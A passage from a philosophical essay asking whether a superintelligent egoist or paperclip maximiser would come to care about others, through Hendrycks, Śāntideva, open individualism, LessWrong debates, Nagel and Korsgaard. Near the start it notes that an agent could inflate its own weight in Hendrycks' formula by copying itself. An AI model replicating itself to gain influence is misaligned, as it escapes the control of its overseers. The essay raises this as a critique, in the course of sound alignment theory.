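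Dividing the credit among copies causes a different problem. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs to shredding 999 of the last 1,000 copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. But according to the critical post, the same reasoning implies that making a million copies of someone being tortured, all in the same torment, would hardly make things worse.

Under the formula, an agent can also reduce everyone else's weight by copying itself. If the agent in the 10-bit example ran as 1,000 identical copies, 1,003 beings would hold the four shared bits, and the weight of each of the other three would fall from 0.1 to about 0.0004. The agent's total score would rise as long as the copies were doing better than the others. Private history with a human wouldn't prevent this, because every copy would have it too.

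Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will naturally converge on caring about connected wellbeing. He reasons that a system can't be competent over long periods without fairly coherent priorities, usable memory and some reason to care whether the processes carrying its aims continue. That is plausible, but it would also be true of a paperclip maximiser, which would need those processes to continue so that they could make paperclips. It doesn't follow that a highly capable AI would care how well anyone's life was going.

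Even if the prediction is right, most people would have little protection. Hendrycks warns that an AI serving hundreds of millions of people in the same generic way would have no particular connection to any of them, and would lose no part of itself by destroying one. He therefore wants designers to give AIs long, private relationships with individual people.

### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva argued for equal concern much earlier. Tradition describes him as a monk at the Buddhist university of Nālandā in India in the eighth century. His poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings.

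Śāntideva imagines a man who won't protect others from suffering because their suffering doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva answers that the suffering of a future body doesn't hurt the man now either, yet he protects himself against it. He also points out that the hand protects the foot, even though the foot's pain doesn't belong to the hand.

An egoist can easily reply to these comparisons. Priest and colleagues point out that someone who drinks too much tonight will cause their own hangover tomorrow, but has no such causal connection with a stranger. The hand and the foot also belong to one working body, whereas people seem to have separate interests.

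The main argument tries to remove the owner altogether:

1. A series or a collection is not a real thing in addition to its members. There is no queue apart from the ants that follow one another, and no army apart from its soldiers, horses and elephants.
2. A person is a series of mental and physical events, so a person isn't a further thing either.
3. So there is nobody to whom suffering belongs.
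4. If suffering has no owner, nothing makes some of it "mine" in a way that could matter.
5. Everyone agrees that we should prevent suffering.
6. So we should prevent all of it.

Many readers connect this argument with abhidharma, an earlier Buddhist theory that persons exist only by convention, as armies do, while momentary events such as a flash of pain are ultimately real. That would explain why Śāntideva dismisses persons but still takes pain seriously. But Priest and colleagues explain that Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing is ultimately real. If we could ignore whatever exists only by convention, we could ignore suffering too.

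Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, attacked Śāntideva's argument in a chapter of *Altruism and Reality* subtitled "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path". Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, quotes his central objection, that to put myself first, I only need to be able to tell myself apart from someone else. I can do that even if persons exist only by convention. Williams concludes that Śāntideva has to deny that persons exist even in this conventional sense. But then a bodhisattva couldn't tell who was in pain and wouldn't know whom to help.

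Barbra Clayton offers a simple solution, which Harris adopts in part. She compares Śāntideva's argument to an argument against discrimination. An employer can tell men from women, but still needs a relevant difference to justify paying them differently. In the same way, I can tell myself from another person and still have no good reason to put myself first.

Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, objects that Williams assumes a person must be an individual. Wetlesen thinks Śāntideva wants us to see other people as part of a larger self. Harris doubts this because the verses plainly describe suffering without an owner. The history of the text may explain the disagreement. Priest and colleagues report that a later editor seems to have written those verses, and that the oldest known version compares the world to a single body instead.

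Siderits gives the fullest reply to Williams. He accepts that persons exist by convention and argues that the convention is useful because it helps prevent suffering, which is bad. For example, people who think of tomorrow's gums as their own are more likely to floss today, so there will be less pain in the world. But we can often prevent other people's suffering too, and we have the same reason to do so. An egoist who treats the boundary between persons as fundamental is following the convention but forgetting its purpose.

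This reply works if suffering is bad no matter who has it. Harris thinks Śāntideva can't establish this just by appealing to general agreement. Most people agree that we should relieve suffering, but they also agree that we may put ourselves first to some extent. Both beliefs may depend on the assumption that suffering belongs to lasting persons, so if the theory of no-self undermines one, it may undermine the other. To test this, Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in flashes unconnected to any other mental event, and reports no intuition that anyone should prevent it.

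Harris calls the result Śāntideva's dilemma. If the ordinary connections between one moment of a life and the next matter, I have a reason to favour my own future. If they don't, I may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including mine. Śāntideva says we should prevent either all suffering or none, and an apathetic agent can choose none.

Another defender of Śāntideva, John Pettit, argues that selfishness will disappear once we stop clinging to the self. Harris replies that this only removes an obstacle to caring about everyone equally. Someone who no longer favours themselves could instead be equally indifferent to everyone.

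The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab argued, with less reliance on the unreality of persons, that suffering is bad in itself and that I am not special enough for mine to matter more than anyone else's. But Priest and colleagues object that suffering always belongs to somebody. Anyone who agrees that it is bad no matter who suffers has already accepted the conclusion.

Other thinkers gave up the ordinary view of the self without becoming altruists. According to the blog post *Two concepts of altruism* (2010), the Hindu philosopher Śaṅkara and the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa both denied that separate selves are ultimately real, but still made one's own liberation from suffering the main goal. All these people had thought hard about what persons are, so their disagreement is some evidence that a clear view of the self doesn't settle how much to care about others.

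Śāntideva may have meant the verses as instructions for meditation rather than as a proof. They appear in his chapter on meditation, and Harris suggests they are for someone who has already decided to help everyone. Such a person can reflect that selves are unreal when they feel selfish, and think about the suffering of ordinary people when they feel apathetic. Meditating this way may well make people kinder, but a machine that hadn't already decided to help would have no reason to try it.

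### One subject in every body

Open individualism is the view that all conscious beings are the same subject of experience. The philosopher Daniel Kolak named and defended it in *I Am You*. He distinguished it from closed individualism, the ordinary view that each person is a separate subject throughout life, and from empty individualism, the view that no subject lasts from one moment to the next.

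An open individualist thinks that you and the fisherman are the same subject, though it seems obvious that you aren't, because you can't feel his toothache. But you can't feel the toothache you had last year either, and it was still yours. On this view, different bodies and memories divide experiences into groups, much as sleep and forgetting divide up a single life, without creating different subjects.

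Arnold Zuboff defended a similar view under the name universalism. He argued that an experience is yours simply because it is immediately present, as if it were happening here and now to you. Every experience is present in this way to whoever has it, so every experience is yours. He also argued from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of millions reached one particular egg, and each of your ancestors needed similar luck. If you are every conscious being, you were bound to exist if anyone did.

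The toothache comparison shows that open individualism is coherent but gives little reason to believe it. The argument from probability is also weaker than it looks. A lottery winner is extraordinarily lucky, but since somebody usually wins, that luck isn't evidence that one person owned all the tickets.

If open individualism were true, though, an egoist wouldn't need a new motive to care about strangers. Avoiding the fisherman's toothache would be ordinary prudence. But prudent people often accept pain in one part of their lives to get something better in another, as when they go to the dentist. If the machine thought everyone's life was its own, it might sacrifice the fisherman just as readily for a larger gain elsewhere.

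The essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* offers a similar hope without claiming that everyone is literally one subject. It suggests that a superintelligence might decide that its essence is the effort to survive, see the same effort in humans, and treat them as part of itself. A commenter asks why recognising a feature of oneself in others should have this effect. Two chess players can each recognise the other's desire to win without either of them wanting to lose.

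The question-and-answer post *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible if We Assume Both Valence Realism and Open Individualism?* applies Kolak's view to AI, together with valence realism, the view that there are objective facts about how good or bad experiences are. Ari Astra, who asked the question, suggests that general intelligence may require consciousness, and that conscious minds ultimately care about how their experiences feel, even if they think they care about something else. A sufficiently intelligent AI would then try to produce good experiences. If it also realised that there was only one subject, it would try to produce them for everyone.

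In this argument, open individualism only extends to others the concern an AI already has for its own experience. It gives a machine no reason to care about others if the machine isn't conscious, or if it is conscious but wants paperclips more than pleasure.

In a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter objects that the argument would also show that Genghis Khan couldn't have existed, because he was intelligent and powerful and didn't care about everyone's experiences. A commenter called Donald asks whether AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, would have recognised its opponent as itself and agreed to a tie if DeepMind had trained it for longer. Donald also complains that no experiment could tell us whether open individualism is true. Someone else replies that people usually defend metaphysical views as better explanations of what we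 already know, not as predictions.

Even agents that all accepted open individualism might not cooperate. Michael Johnson, who also answered Astra's question, thinks that agents that locate experience in computations would struggle to coordinate with agents that locate it in physical matter, because they would disagree about which systems are conscious and compete for resources. A machine that chose the wrong view might conclude that people aren't conscious.

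### Hedonism without an ego

In the LessWrong post *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Jonatas argues that we know directly that good feelings are good and bad feelings are bad, and that other supposed values are either useful only as means to good feelings or mistaken. He also thinks that personal identity is an illusion, and that a superintelligence would find both points trivial.

A commenter called Carl reconstructed the argument in five steps:

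1. Pleasure and pain are intrinsically motivating for minds that depend on them.
2. People seem to want many different things, but all of these are ways to get pleasure or avoid pain.
3. So an intelligent agent that reflects on its desires becomes an egoistic hedonist, who pursues only its own pleasure.
4. The ordinary idea of a person doesn't fit a purely physical world. The agent realises that there is no ego, so it gives up egoism.
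5. It is left with hedonism, and tries to maximise everyone's pleasure.

Jonatas accepted this summary, but he preferred "good and bad feelings" to "pleasure and pain", so as to include things like love and curiosity.

Carl questioned how Jonatas uses direct experience. Jonatas trusts the felt goodness of pleasure but dismisses our apparent direct experience of our own continued existence as an illusion. We also feel only our own pleasure directly. Jonatas partly conceded this, suggesting that someone who was 100% certain of their own feelings and 95% certain of other people's might give their own 5% more weight. That is still close to equal concern, but it means the argument from direct experience supports a slight preference for oneself.

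Step 2 also drew objections. One commenter wants to know about the future, even though the knowledge will be of little use and being right will bring much less pleasure than other ways of spending the time. Jonatas would call this an error, but Carl asked what standard makes it one. Carl also noted that programmers can already write software whose preferences have nothing to do with pleasure or pain, so even if the theory is right about what matters, it may not predict what a machine will do.

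The question of what follows if the self isn't a deep fact comes up again at step 4. Jonatas wrote that there is no logical basis for privileging one's own viewpoint, and a commenter replied that there is no logical basis for *not* privileging it either. Someone else defended Jonatas by arguing that no person is objectively more important than others, so no one should believe that they are. But an agent can favour itself without believing it is more important, just as a football fan can want her team to win without thinking it deserves to.

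Another commenter argued that even if the "you" of a year from now is only somewhat similar to the present "you", that doesn't mean you shouldn't favour that person over everyone else. A designer could give a machine the goal of helping whatever is causally continuous with it. The machine could pursue this goal without believing in a deep self, just as a gardener can look after one particular hedge without believing it has one.

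Jonatas replied that such a goal wouldn't be rational from what the philosopher David Pearce calls a "God's-eye view", which favours no perspective over another. Pearce expects a fully developed superintelligence to understand every first-person perspective and weigh them all impartially. He compares an agent's sense of being at the centre of things to a cognitive bias that helped our ancestors survive, and expects greater intelligence to correct it, as science has corrected other biases.

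Seeing no sharp line between its own interests and others' might make an agent ethical if it started out caring about its own experiences and thought of its partiality as a mistake. But understanding a perspective doesn't always lead to caring about it. A good interrogator may know exactly what a prisoner fears without caring about the prisoner. Pearce grants that greater concern doesn't guarantee action, since growing sympathy for animals hasn't ended factory farming. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but accepts that if one is possible, the orthogonality thesis is probably true.

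Jonatas agrees that people could build a machine to make paperclips. He claims only that a general superintelligence acting of its own accord wouldn't choose that goal, because it would be rational enough to see what is good. One commenter noticed that his use of "rational" includes doing what is ethically good, so making a machine rational in this sense is as hard as making it ethical.

### What each result needs

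| Where concern ends up | What the egoist must accept besides a blurred boundary | What this means for the fisherman |
|---|---|---|
| On the present moment | Only what is happening to it now gives it a reason to act | No help |
| Spread by degrees | Its reasons to care about a being depend on how much of its identity that being carries | Almost no weight |
| Equal, because suffering has no owner | Suffering gives every agent a reason to prevent it | Equal weight |
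| Equal, because there is one subject | It is literally every conscious being, and it cares about all its own experiences | Equal weight, but it may sacrifice him for a larger gain |

The premise that suffering gives everyone a reason to relieve it provides the most direct argument for helping the fisherman, but like Parfit's similar claim, it doesn't depend on a blurred boundary. Doubts about the self could make an agent that accepted this premise less inclined to put itself first, but they wouldn't be why the fisherman's suffering mattered.

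Open individualism requires less new motivation but much stronger metaphysical assumptions. An egoist who accepted that everyone is the same person could go on looking after itself. But a superintelligence would first have to become convinced of this view, which very few philosophers hold, and prefer it to Parfit's more modest view that there is no deep fact about who is who.

Graded concern is probably the easiest result for an egoist to reach. It may already care about its future self because they share memories and plans, and it only has to notice that some other beings share a few of these too. This probably gives it little reason to care about a fisherman it has never met.

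## Nagel: from prudence to altruism

Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from two things that nearly everyone believes, that the present is only one time among others and that each of us is only one person among others. It doesn't depend on any theory of what people are, so it would be just as good or bad if each of us had a soul completely separate from everyone else's.

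Nagel wanted to show that reason requires altruism. As Adrian Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism*, a pure altruist acts because another person's interest is itself a reason to act. Nagel wasn't thinking mainly of heroic sacrifice. He began with prudence because he thought it works in the same way as altruism.

### Learning Italian in March

One of Nagel's examples is learning Italian before a trip to Italy. Suppose Nora has a dangerous hazelnut allergy and is flying to Rome in June. In June she will have an excellent reason to be able to ask a waiter what is in a tart. Does she have a reason to study Italian now, in March, even though she doesn't feel like it?

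Most people would say yes. But on a view that goes back to Hume, people's reasons come from the desires they have now. If none of Nora's desires in March has anything to do with June, she has no reason to study. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) lists the consequences of this view that Nagel found absurd. On this view, people may have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want to do. They may also have a reason to prepare for something they expect to have reason not to do, or to do something now that they will later have reason to undo.

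Nagel's alternative relies on a distinction between dated and timeless reasons. A dated reason is a reason to act at a particular time. A timeless reason counts in favour of an event whenever it happens, and so in favour of anything that would help bring it about. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* quotes Nagel's definition, in which a reason is a feature an event can have, such as saving someone from choking. Everybody has some reason to help bring about an event with this feature, though other reasons might outweigh this one.

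The definition doesn't include the time of the decision. So if there is a reason for Nora to be able to ask about hazelnuts in June, she already has a reason in March to do what would make that possible. Piper explains that the same holiday gives a traveller a reason to enrol in an Italian course now and a reason to speak Italian on arrival.

Nagel then asks what goes wrong if someone recognises only dated reasons. On 12 June, Nora thinks, "I need to ask about hazelnuts now." This judgment is tensed. In March or December, she could make the tenseless judgment that on 12 June, Nora needs to ask about hazelnuts. The tensed judgment adds only that today is 12 June, which locates Nora in time but adds no information about the tart or how bad it would be to choke.

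Suppose the tensed judgment motivates Nora to act, but the tenseless one does not. In March she agrees that she needs to ask about hazelnuts on 12 June, but sees no reason to do anything about it. Nagel thinks she is dissociated from her own future, because she treats the present as real in a way that June is not, even though she knows that June will be just as present when it comes.

According to Piper, someone who recognised only dated reasons would have no reason to prepare for the future or to regret having failed to prepare. Nora could be choking on the restaurant floor and still not think she had made a mistake by not studying in March, because she had no reason to study then.

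Nagel accepts that every action involves a desire, but he thinks some desires result from seeing a reason. Nora may want to study Italian because she realises she will need it. Her desire helps explain why she opens the book, but it didn't give her a reason to open it.

### Prudence without timeless reasons

MacIntosh defends Hume by arguing that a rational agent's present preferences limit the preferences it should have later. If an agent prefers an outcome, it should usually keep that preference, because keeping it makes the outcome more likely. Nora wants to stay alive, so she has reason both to keep wanting this and to learn some Italian.

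There are exceptions. In an example MacIntosh takes from the philosopher David Schmidtz, a man wants to be attractive to women, but having that desire makes him unattractive. He should therefore drop the desire, but his present desire still justifies the change. MacIntosh concludes that Hume's theory already recommends prudence wherever prudence is rational. Demanding more would override what people care about now.

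This resembles Bostrom's principle that an agent has reason to keep its final goals stable. It suits a machine that controls its own goals better than it suits people, who can't stop their tastes from changing as they age. It also shows that an agent can plan for centuries without recognising timeless reasons. A paperclip maximiser, for example, only needs a present desire for there to be more paperclips later.

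But if Nora had never cared about what happens in June, she would break no rule in MacIntosh's theory by ignoring it. Nagel would say that she had overlooked a reason, but MacIntosh would deny that the reason existed.

Changes in values are a harder case for Nagel. Parfit's young Russian socialist expects to want his estates back in middle age. If reasons are timeless, this future desire seems to give him a reason to protect the estates now, even though he thinks the desire will be corrupt. Piper makes the related point that people can change their minds about very important things without becoming someone else, so the interests I will have later aren't automatically interests I have now. Timeless reasons are most plausible for things like choking, which Nora will mind in June even if her ideals have changed.

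Piper accepts that reasons are timeless but doubts that this is enough to explain what people do. Something in the present, such as the thought of the trip, still has to get Nora to open the book.

### The man at the next table

Nora does learn Italian, and in June a waiter tells her that the tart is full of hazelnut paste. At the next table, a stranger mentions that he has the same allergy, then orders the tart. Is his danger a reason for Nora to warn him?

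Nagel models his answer on the argument about time. Just as Nora can describe 12 June without saying that it is now, she can describe the restaurant without saying which person she is. She can say that a woman called Nora is allergic to hazelnuts, and that the man at the next table is too. Nagel calls this the impersonal standpoint. To return to her own point of view, Nora need only add "I am Nora". In Piper's example, "I need a laptop" amounts to "Piper needs a laptop" plus "I am Piper".

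| | Prudence | Altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow judgment | "I need to avoid hazelnuts now" | "I need to avoid hazelnuts" |
| Wider judgment | On 12 June, Nora needs to avoid hazelnuts | Nora needs to avoid hazelnuts |
| What connects them | "Today is 12 June" | "I am Nora" |
| What goes wrong if only the narrow judgment leads to action | The present seems uniquely real | One person seems uniquely real |
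| What kind of reasons there must be | Timeless | Agent-neutral |

When Nora judges that she has a reason to refuse the tart, she accepts a justification for refusing it, and this can lead her to act. Nagel calls this the judgment's motivational content. If the impersonal judgment that Nora has a reason to refuse the tart had no such content for her, adding "I am Nora" would have to supply it. But Nagel holds that moving between the personal and impersonal standpoints makes "no difference in what is conceived to be the case", as Thomas (2026) quotes him in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*. Nora learns from "I am Nora" only which person in the restaurant she is.

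Nora would then be dissociated from herself. She would care about her needs when she thought of them as hers, but not when she thought of them as the needs of a woman in a restaurant, although these are the same needs. Nagel regards this as a practical form of solipsism, the view that nobody else has a mind. A practical solipsist may believe in other minds, but decides what to do as if other people were less real.

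To avoid dissociation, Nora's judgment about the woman in the restaurant must be able to motivate her before she adds that she is that woman. Until she adds this, both the woman and the man are simply "someone" in her judgment. The reason must therefore be something like "this would stop someone choking", which is agent-neutral and applies to the man too.

The principle that each person has reason to promote their own interests fails the test. As Piper explains, it justifies nothing for Nora from the impersonal standpoint until she adds which person she is. Nagel concluded in 1970 that all acceptable reasons are agent-neutral.

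### An egoist who believes in other people

An egoist can agree with much of this and still let the man eat the tart. Suppose Nora thinks, "He is as real as I am, and choking would be just as bad for him. So he has a reason to avoid his tart, and I have a reason to avoid mine." She doesn't think she is special. She believes each person has reason to promote their own good, and if their positions were reversed, she would agree that the man had no reason to warn her.

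Nagel doubts that people think like this. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) explains his appeal to resentment. If Nora found out that the man had known about her tart and kept quiet, she would resent his silence as well as dislike it. In resenting it, she would be thinking that her danger gave him a reason to speak up. She was just a person to him. So she already believes that a person's danger gives strangers a reason to help.

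This is good evidence that most people aren't consistent egoists. But a consistent egoist could give up the resentment. She could be upset with the man as she might be with a falling branch, without thinking he had ignored a reason.

She can also look at herself from outside without becoming dissociated. Nicholas Sturgeon made this point in a 1974 reply to Nagel. In an example that Thomas reports, a baseball player judges that the runner on first base has reason to try to steal second. The judgment can move him to run if he also knows that he is the runner. The fielders can agree that the runner has this reason while trying to get him out.

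Nagel could reply that people who take up the impersonal standpoint have to set aside who they are, so the player isn't allowed to use the fact that he is the runner. But Sturgeon argues that Nagel also has to assume that an impersonal judgment can move people only if they can infer from it what *they* want or have reason to do. If they must ignore who they are, they can never make that inference, so no impersonal judgment could move anyone.

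This would be true of agent-neutral judgments too. Everyone in the restaurant might agree that someone ought to warn the man, yet stay seated until one of them thought, "I could do it." If people must ignore who they are, the altruist is as dissociated as the egoist, and if they needn't, neither is dissociated.

A similar reply works against the argument about time. In March, Nora can say that June is just as real as March, and that at each time she has reason to do what she wants then. Few people find this convincing, probably because Nora herself will choke in June. But that is a fact about who will choke, not about whether June is real. An egoist can therefore use Sidgwick's distinction between one person and another to accept prudence and reject altruism, without treating anyone as less real.

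### What Nagel gave up

Nagel retreated in two stages. In a postscript to the book, which Korsgaard quotes, he wrote that the argument showed only that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral reason. The original reason might keep "some independent force". Nora would still have a reason to stop anyone's choking, but she might have an additional reason to stop her own.

Nagel later decided that some agent-relative reasons have no agent-neutral counterpart. Thomas thinks he gave up his argument because of Sturgeon's objections. Korsgaard emphasises Bernard Williams's criticism that under utilitarianism, people would have to serve everyone's goals impartially and so could not be guided by the commitments that make their lives their own. Das writes in *Prudence, Identity, and Value* (2003) that Nagel stopped claiming that all reasons are agent-neutral but still held that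 they are timeless.

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, illustrates the new position with someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist. This person has a reason to practise, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he does. If he has a bad headache, however, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. Nagel thinks, roughly, that desires we simply find ourselves with, such as the desire for pain to stop, give everyone reasons, while the ambitions we adopt give reasons mainly to us.

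Suppose the man at the next table also hopes to eat at every café in Rome that his favourite novelist mentioned. Nora has a reason to stop him from choking, but hardly any reason to help him find the next café. If failing would make him miserable, she has some reason to help, but only because misery is bad.

*The View from Nowhere* (1986) keeps this position. According to Korsgaard, it discusses three kinds of agent-relative reasons: reasons that come from a person's own projects, reasons that come from special ties, such as those between parents and children, and reasons not to treat people in certain ways, even when doing so would have better results.

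Nagel's example of the third kind is a car accident on a lonely road. The passengers are badly hurt, and the driver finds a house with a car in the garage. The frightened owner locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild behind. If the driver twisted the child's arm, the owner might reveal where the keys are. A hurt arm is a much smaller evil than the passengers not reaching a hospital, yet most people feel a powerful reason not to twist it.

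Nagel thinks such reasons are hard to explain. An agent with only agent-neutral reasons would compare the outcomes and twist the arm. So even if the 1970 argument had succeeded, an agent who followed it might have cared about everyone equally and been too ready to hurt one person to help others.

### Pain as simply bad

Nagel still believed that other people's pain gives us reasons, but he now argued for this directly. In the lectures he imagines someone in hospital with severe burns. The patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the man groaning in the next bed could give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel calls the question "crazy", because the other man's pain is just as awful, and its awfulness is a reason to want it relieved.

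Nagel adds that the egoist's position looks odd from outside. If pain is bad only for the person who has it, Nora has a reason to take an aspirin for her headache, but there is no reason for her to *have* an aspirin. She would then have to believe that everyone is right to pursue something that matters only to them.

Nagel sees three possibilities: severe pain isn't bad at all, it is bad only for the person who has it, or it is simply bad. He thinks the third is so natural that anyone who denies it should have to argue against it. People with burns want the pain to stop because of how it feels, and nobody has to teach them to want this.

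An agent that accepted this view would treat people much better than a paperclip maximiser would. Nagel thinks that if a stranger is in much worse pain than you are, and you have only one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger. He also thinks that if anything has agent-neutral value, then life, health, food and the general freedom to run one's own life do.

But Nagel no longer accuses the egoist of inconsistency. He admits that it is "logically conceivable" that pain gives reasons only to the person who has it, and says that he finds his own view self-evident, which makes it hard to argue for. A careful reasoner could discover an inconsistency by checking its judgments against one another, but this may not lead it to ethics if it has to find the badness of other people's pain obvious.

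### A recent attempt to revive the argument

Philosophers still disagree about Nagel's original argument. Michael Ridge has called it ingenious and suggested that Nagel may have abandoned it too soon. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail. Thomas tries to defend Nagel's conclusion with a different thought experiment.

Imagine an observer who isn't any particular person but knows every fact about the world. It knows what it is like to be Nora, what it is like to be the man at the next table, and that each of them has a sense of being themselves. It also controls what they both do. Thomas thinks it would have no reason to make Nora put her own interests above the man's, because there is nothing special about hers.

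The observer then jumps into Nora's mind and finds itself thinking, "I am Nora." Thomas argues that it has learned nothing, since it already knew that Nora feels like Nora. It can now speak with her mouth but not the man's, so its options have changed. But Thomas argues that if "I am Nora" isn't new information, it can't provide a new reason to favour her.

Unlike Nagel's version, this one doesn't require anyone to forget who they are. Thomas also accepts the consequence that, once we take all the facts into account, there is no reason to promote the baseball runner's interests over those of any other player.

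But the egoist doesn't need "I am Nora" to be new information. The observer already knew that the allergy gave Nora a reason to protect herself, and after the jump that reason applies to the observer, because it is now Nora. Promises work the same way. Suppose Nora has promised to phone her mother tonight. The observer knows about the promise but hasn't made one itself. When it becomes Nora, it has a promise to keep, although it has learned nothing new about who promised what.

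Thomas could deny that Nora has any special reason to keep her own promise, beyond the reason anyone has to want people to keep promises. But he would then have to accept the kind of theory that Nagel came to think leaves too little room for people's own commitments.

The argument also has a gap at the start. Thomas says the observer treats everyone equally because it has no reason to do otherwise, not because it has a reason to help everyone equally. At this stage it has no reason to adopt the principle that its decisions should promote people's interests, so it could let both Nora and the man eat the tart without favouring either. Removing a reason to favour oneself doesn't provide a reason to help anyone, which is the same difficulty Harris raised for Śāntideva.

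### Equal reality without a blurred boundary

Nagel's argument is unaffected if Parfit is wrong and there is always a deep fact about who is who. Nora and the man can be completely separate people and still be equally real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of altruism likewise sets aside doubts about whether the self is real or lasts through time, and still asks why anyone should care about others.

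Nagel's starting point, that other people are as real as oneself, is also much less controversial than Parfit's. Most people already believe it. A superintelligence would have to know a lot about people to predict what they will do, though it might still doubt that they have experiences.

The paperclip maximiser needn't be a practical solipsist either, because "This would make more paperclips" could motivate it just as strongly if it didn't know which machine it was. Its goal would pass Nagel's 1970 test better than most human goals do. But the test would give it no reason to care about the choking man unless it already accepted that choking gives someone a reason.

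An egoist accepts this, at least about the man, but she still needs a way to get from "he has a reason to avoid the tart" to "I have a reason to warn him". Petersen's machine has a similar problem when it knows what its designers want but doesn't yet have a reason to want it too. Nagel's later claim that pain is bad whoever has it would give the egoist a reason to speak up, but she would have to accept that claim as well as the fact that the man is real.

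## Korsgaard: whether agency itself commits an agent to ethics

Nora could agree that the man at the next table had a reason to avoid hazelnuts and still deny that she had a reason to warn him. Korsgaard thinks no agent can keep its reasons private in this way. If she is right, a superintelligence could become ethical without doubting the boundary between itself and others. Her account of what makes someone a single agent also gives this boundary a purpose that Parfit's arguments don't address.

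### One body and one life

In her 1989 reply to Parfit, Korsgaard starts with what unifies a person at a single moment. She gives the example of a patient whose surgeons had disconnected the two halves of his brain. He pushed his wife away with one hand while trying to hug her with the other. He had only one body, so neither movement could succeed until he settled the conflict. Korsgaard thinks we are all in this position to some extent. We have many desires and one body, so we have to act as one agent, whether or not a soul unifies us.

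Much the same is true over time. Friendships and careers take years, and even someone who puts an egg on to boil is counting on their future self to take it out. Korsgaard therefore doubts that an agent could identify only with its present self. She reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Parfit compared a person to a nation, a group of people who share a history and a territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists once those people have adopted a way of making decisions together. It may be unclear who belongs to a nation, but a state that holds an election needs, for practical reasons, a list of voters. Nobody thinks this list records a deep fact about the voters.

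If this is right, step 4 of Petersen's argument is much weaker. An agent has a reason to treat its own future differently from that of a fisherman on another continent, because it is running its own life and not his. That reason doesn't depend on a sharp line between them, so the agent still has it after discovering that the line is blurred.

### Agents that can have copies

Korsgaard accepts that her argument ties agents to bodies only because of the technology we have. In an example she takes from Nagel, everyone over thirty is replaced each year by a new replica. She thinks each series would count as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep its friends. But she doesn't think several copies existing at once would be one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life.

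Suppose a program that runs a paperclip factory copies itself, and the copy takes over a factory abroad. On Korsgaard's account, the programs are two agents if each makes its own decisions, but more like one company with two offices if they have a shared way of deciding. Some cases will be unclear, such as programs that share only some decisions, but the fisherman's case is clear.

Korsgaard says that two people who communicate can act as a single agent for a particular activity, so a machine that needed a person's help might have to make some decisions with that person. But a superintelligence could probably manage without the help.

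Korsgaard also thinks it matters who changes an agent. A coward who takes a drug because she wants to be brave can remain the same person even if she changes a lot, but she may not if a surgeon alters her from outside. A machine that reasoned its way from paperclips to ethics could therefore regard the ethical machine it would become as itself. But it would still have Bostrom's instrumental reason to keep its original goal.

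### Anomaly's objections

Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, defends Parfit against this reply. He points out that a good friendship can last a few years and a rewarding project only a few weeks. These may require an agent to identify with its near future, but they don't unite a whole life. Parfit can accept this, since he thinks people usually have strong psychological connections with their near future.

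Anomaly also objects to Korsgaard's use of Kant. Korsgaard thinks we can legitimately see ourselves either from a theoretical standpoint, as natural objects whose behaviour we try to explain, or from a practical one, as agents who have to decide what to do. Suppose we conclude from the theoretical standpoint that Picasso at 75 was not the same person as Picasso at 25, and from the practical standpoint that he was. Anomaly thinks Korsgaard must then either accept a contradiction or say that each claim is true only from its own standpoint, in which case we can never describe people as they really are.

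Korsgaard might say instead that believing in our own unity is useful even if it isn't true. Anomaly compares this with an example from Robert Nozick, in which a mother sees strong evidence that her son committed a terrible crime. It may be better for her not to believe it, but that doesn't make him innocent.

His most persuasive point is that practical decisions often depend on theoretical beliefs. We can't choose between two subway trains without beliefs about where they go. Someone who becomes convinced that a teletransporter would move them rather than kill them no longer has fear of death as a reason to prefer a plane.

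So Korsgaard can't keep metaphysics out of our decisions altogether, but she can still ask how much weight a fact about identity should have. Anomaly stresses that Parfit's moderate claim only permits us to care less about our distant future. A machine that accepted the claim would therefore still need a reason to care about the fisherman.

### Why a reflective agent needs reasons

Korsgaard (1996), in *The sources of normativity*, tries to provide such a reason. In one of her examples, a lawyer's rich client has left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a newer, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could easily destroy the newer will.

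The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she destroyed the will, but she can ask whether that feeling is a good reason not to do it. She has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm. Destroying this will would do good, so she is tempted to ignore the feeling and do whatever is most useful. But she can ask the same question about usefulness. She feels drawn to it, just as she felt drawn to honesty, and neither feeling proves that she has a reason to act on it.

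Korsgaard thinks other animals simply act on their desires, while people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once they ask, they need a reason before they can decide. For Korsgaard, to call something a reason is to say that it has survived this questioning.

Some intelligent agents may not have to ask whether to act on their desires. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, wonders why the part of us that reflects must decide anything, when it could just watch what the rest of us believes and does. A paperclip maximiser could inspect every detail of its goal and ask only which version of itself would make the most clips. It would know far more about its desires than we know about ours, but it would never wonder whether to act on them. Petersen's machine is a better candidate for asking that question because it is still working out what its goal is.

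### From a role to one's own humanity

Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that an agent must act on principles it could will as laws. She illustrates this with three principles based on an example from Plato:

- I will keep my weapon, because I want it.
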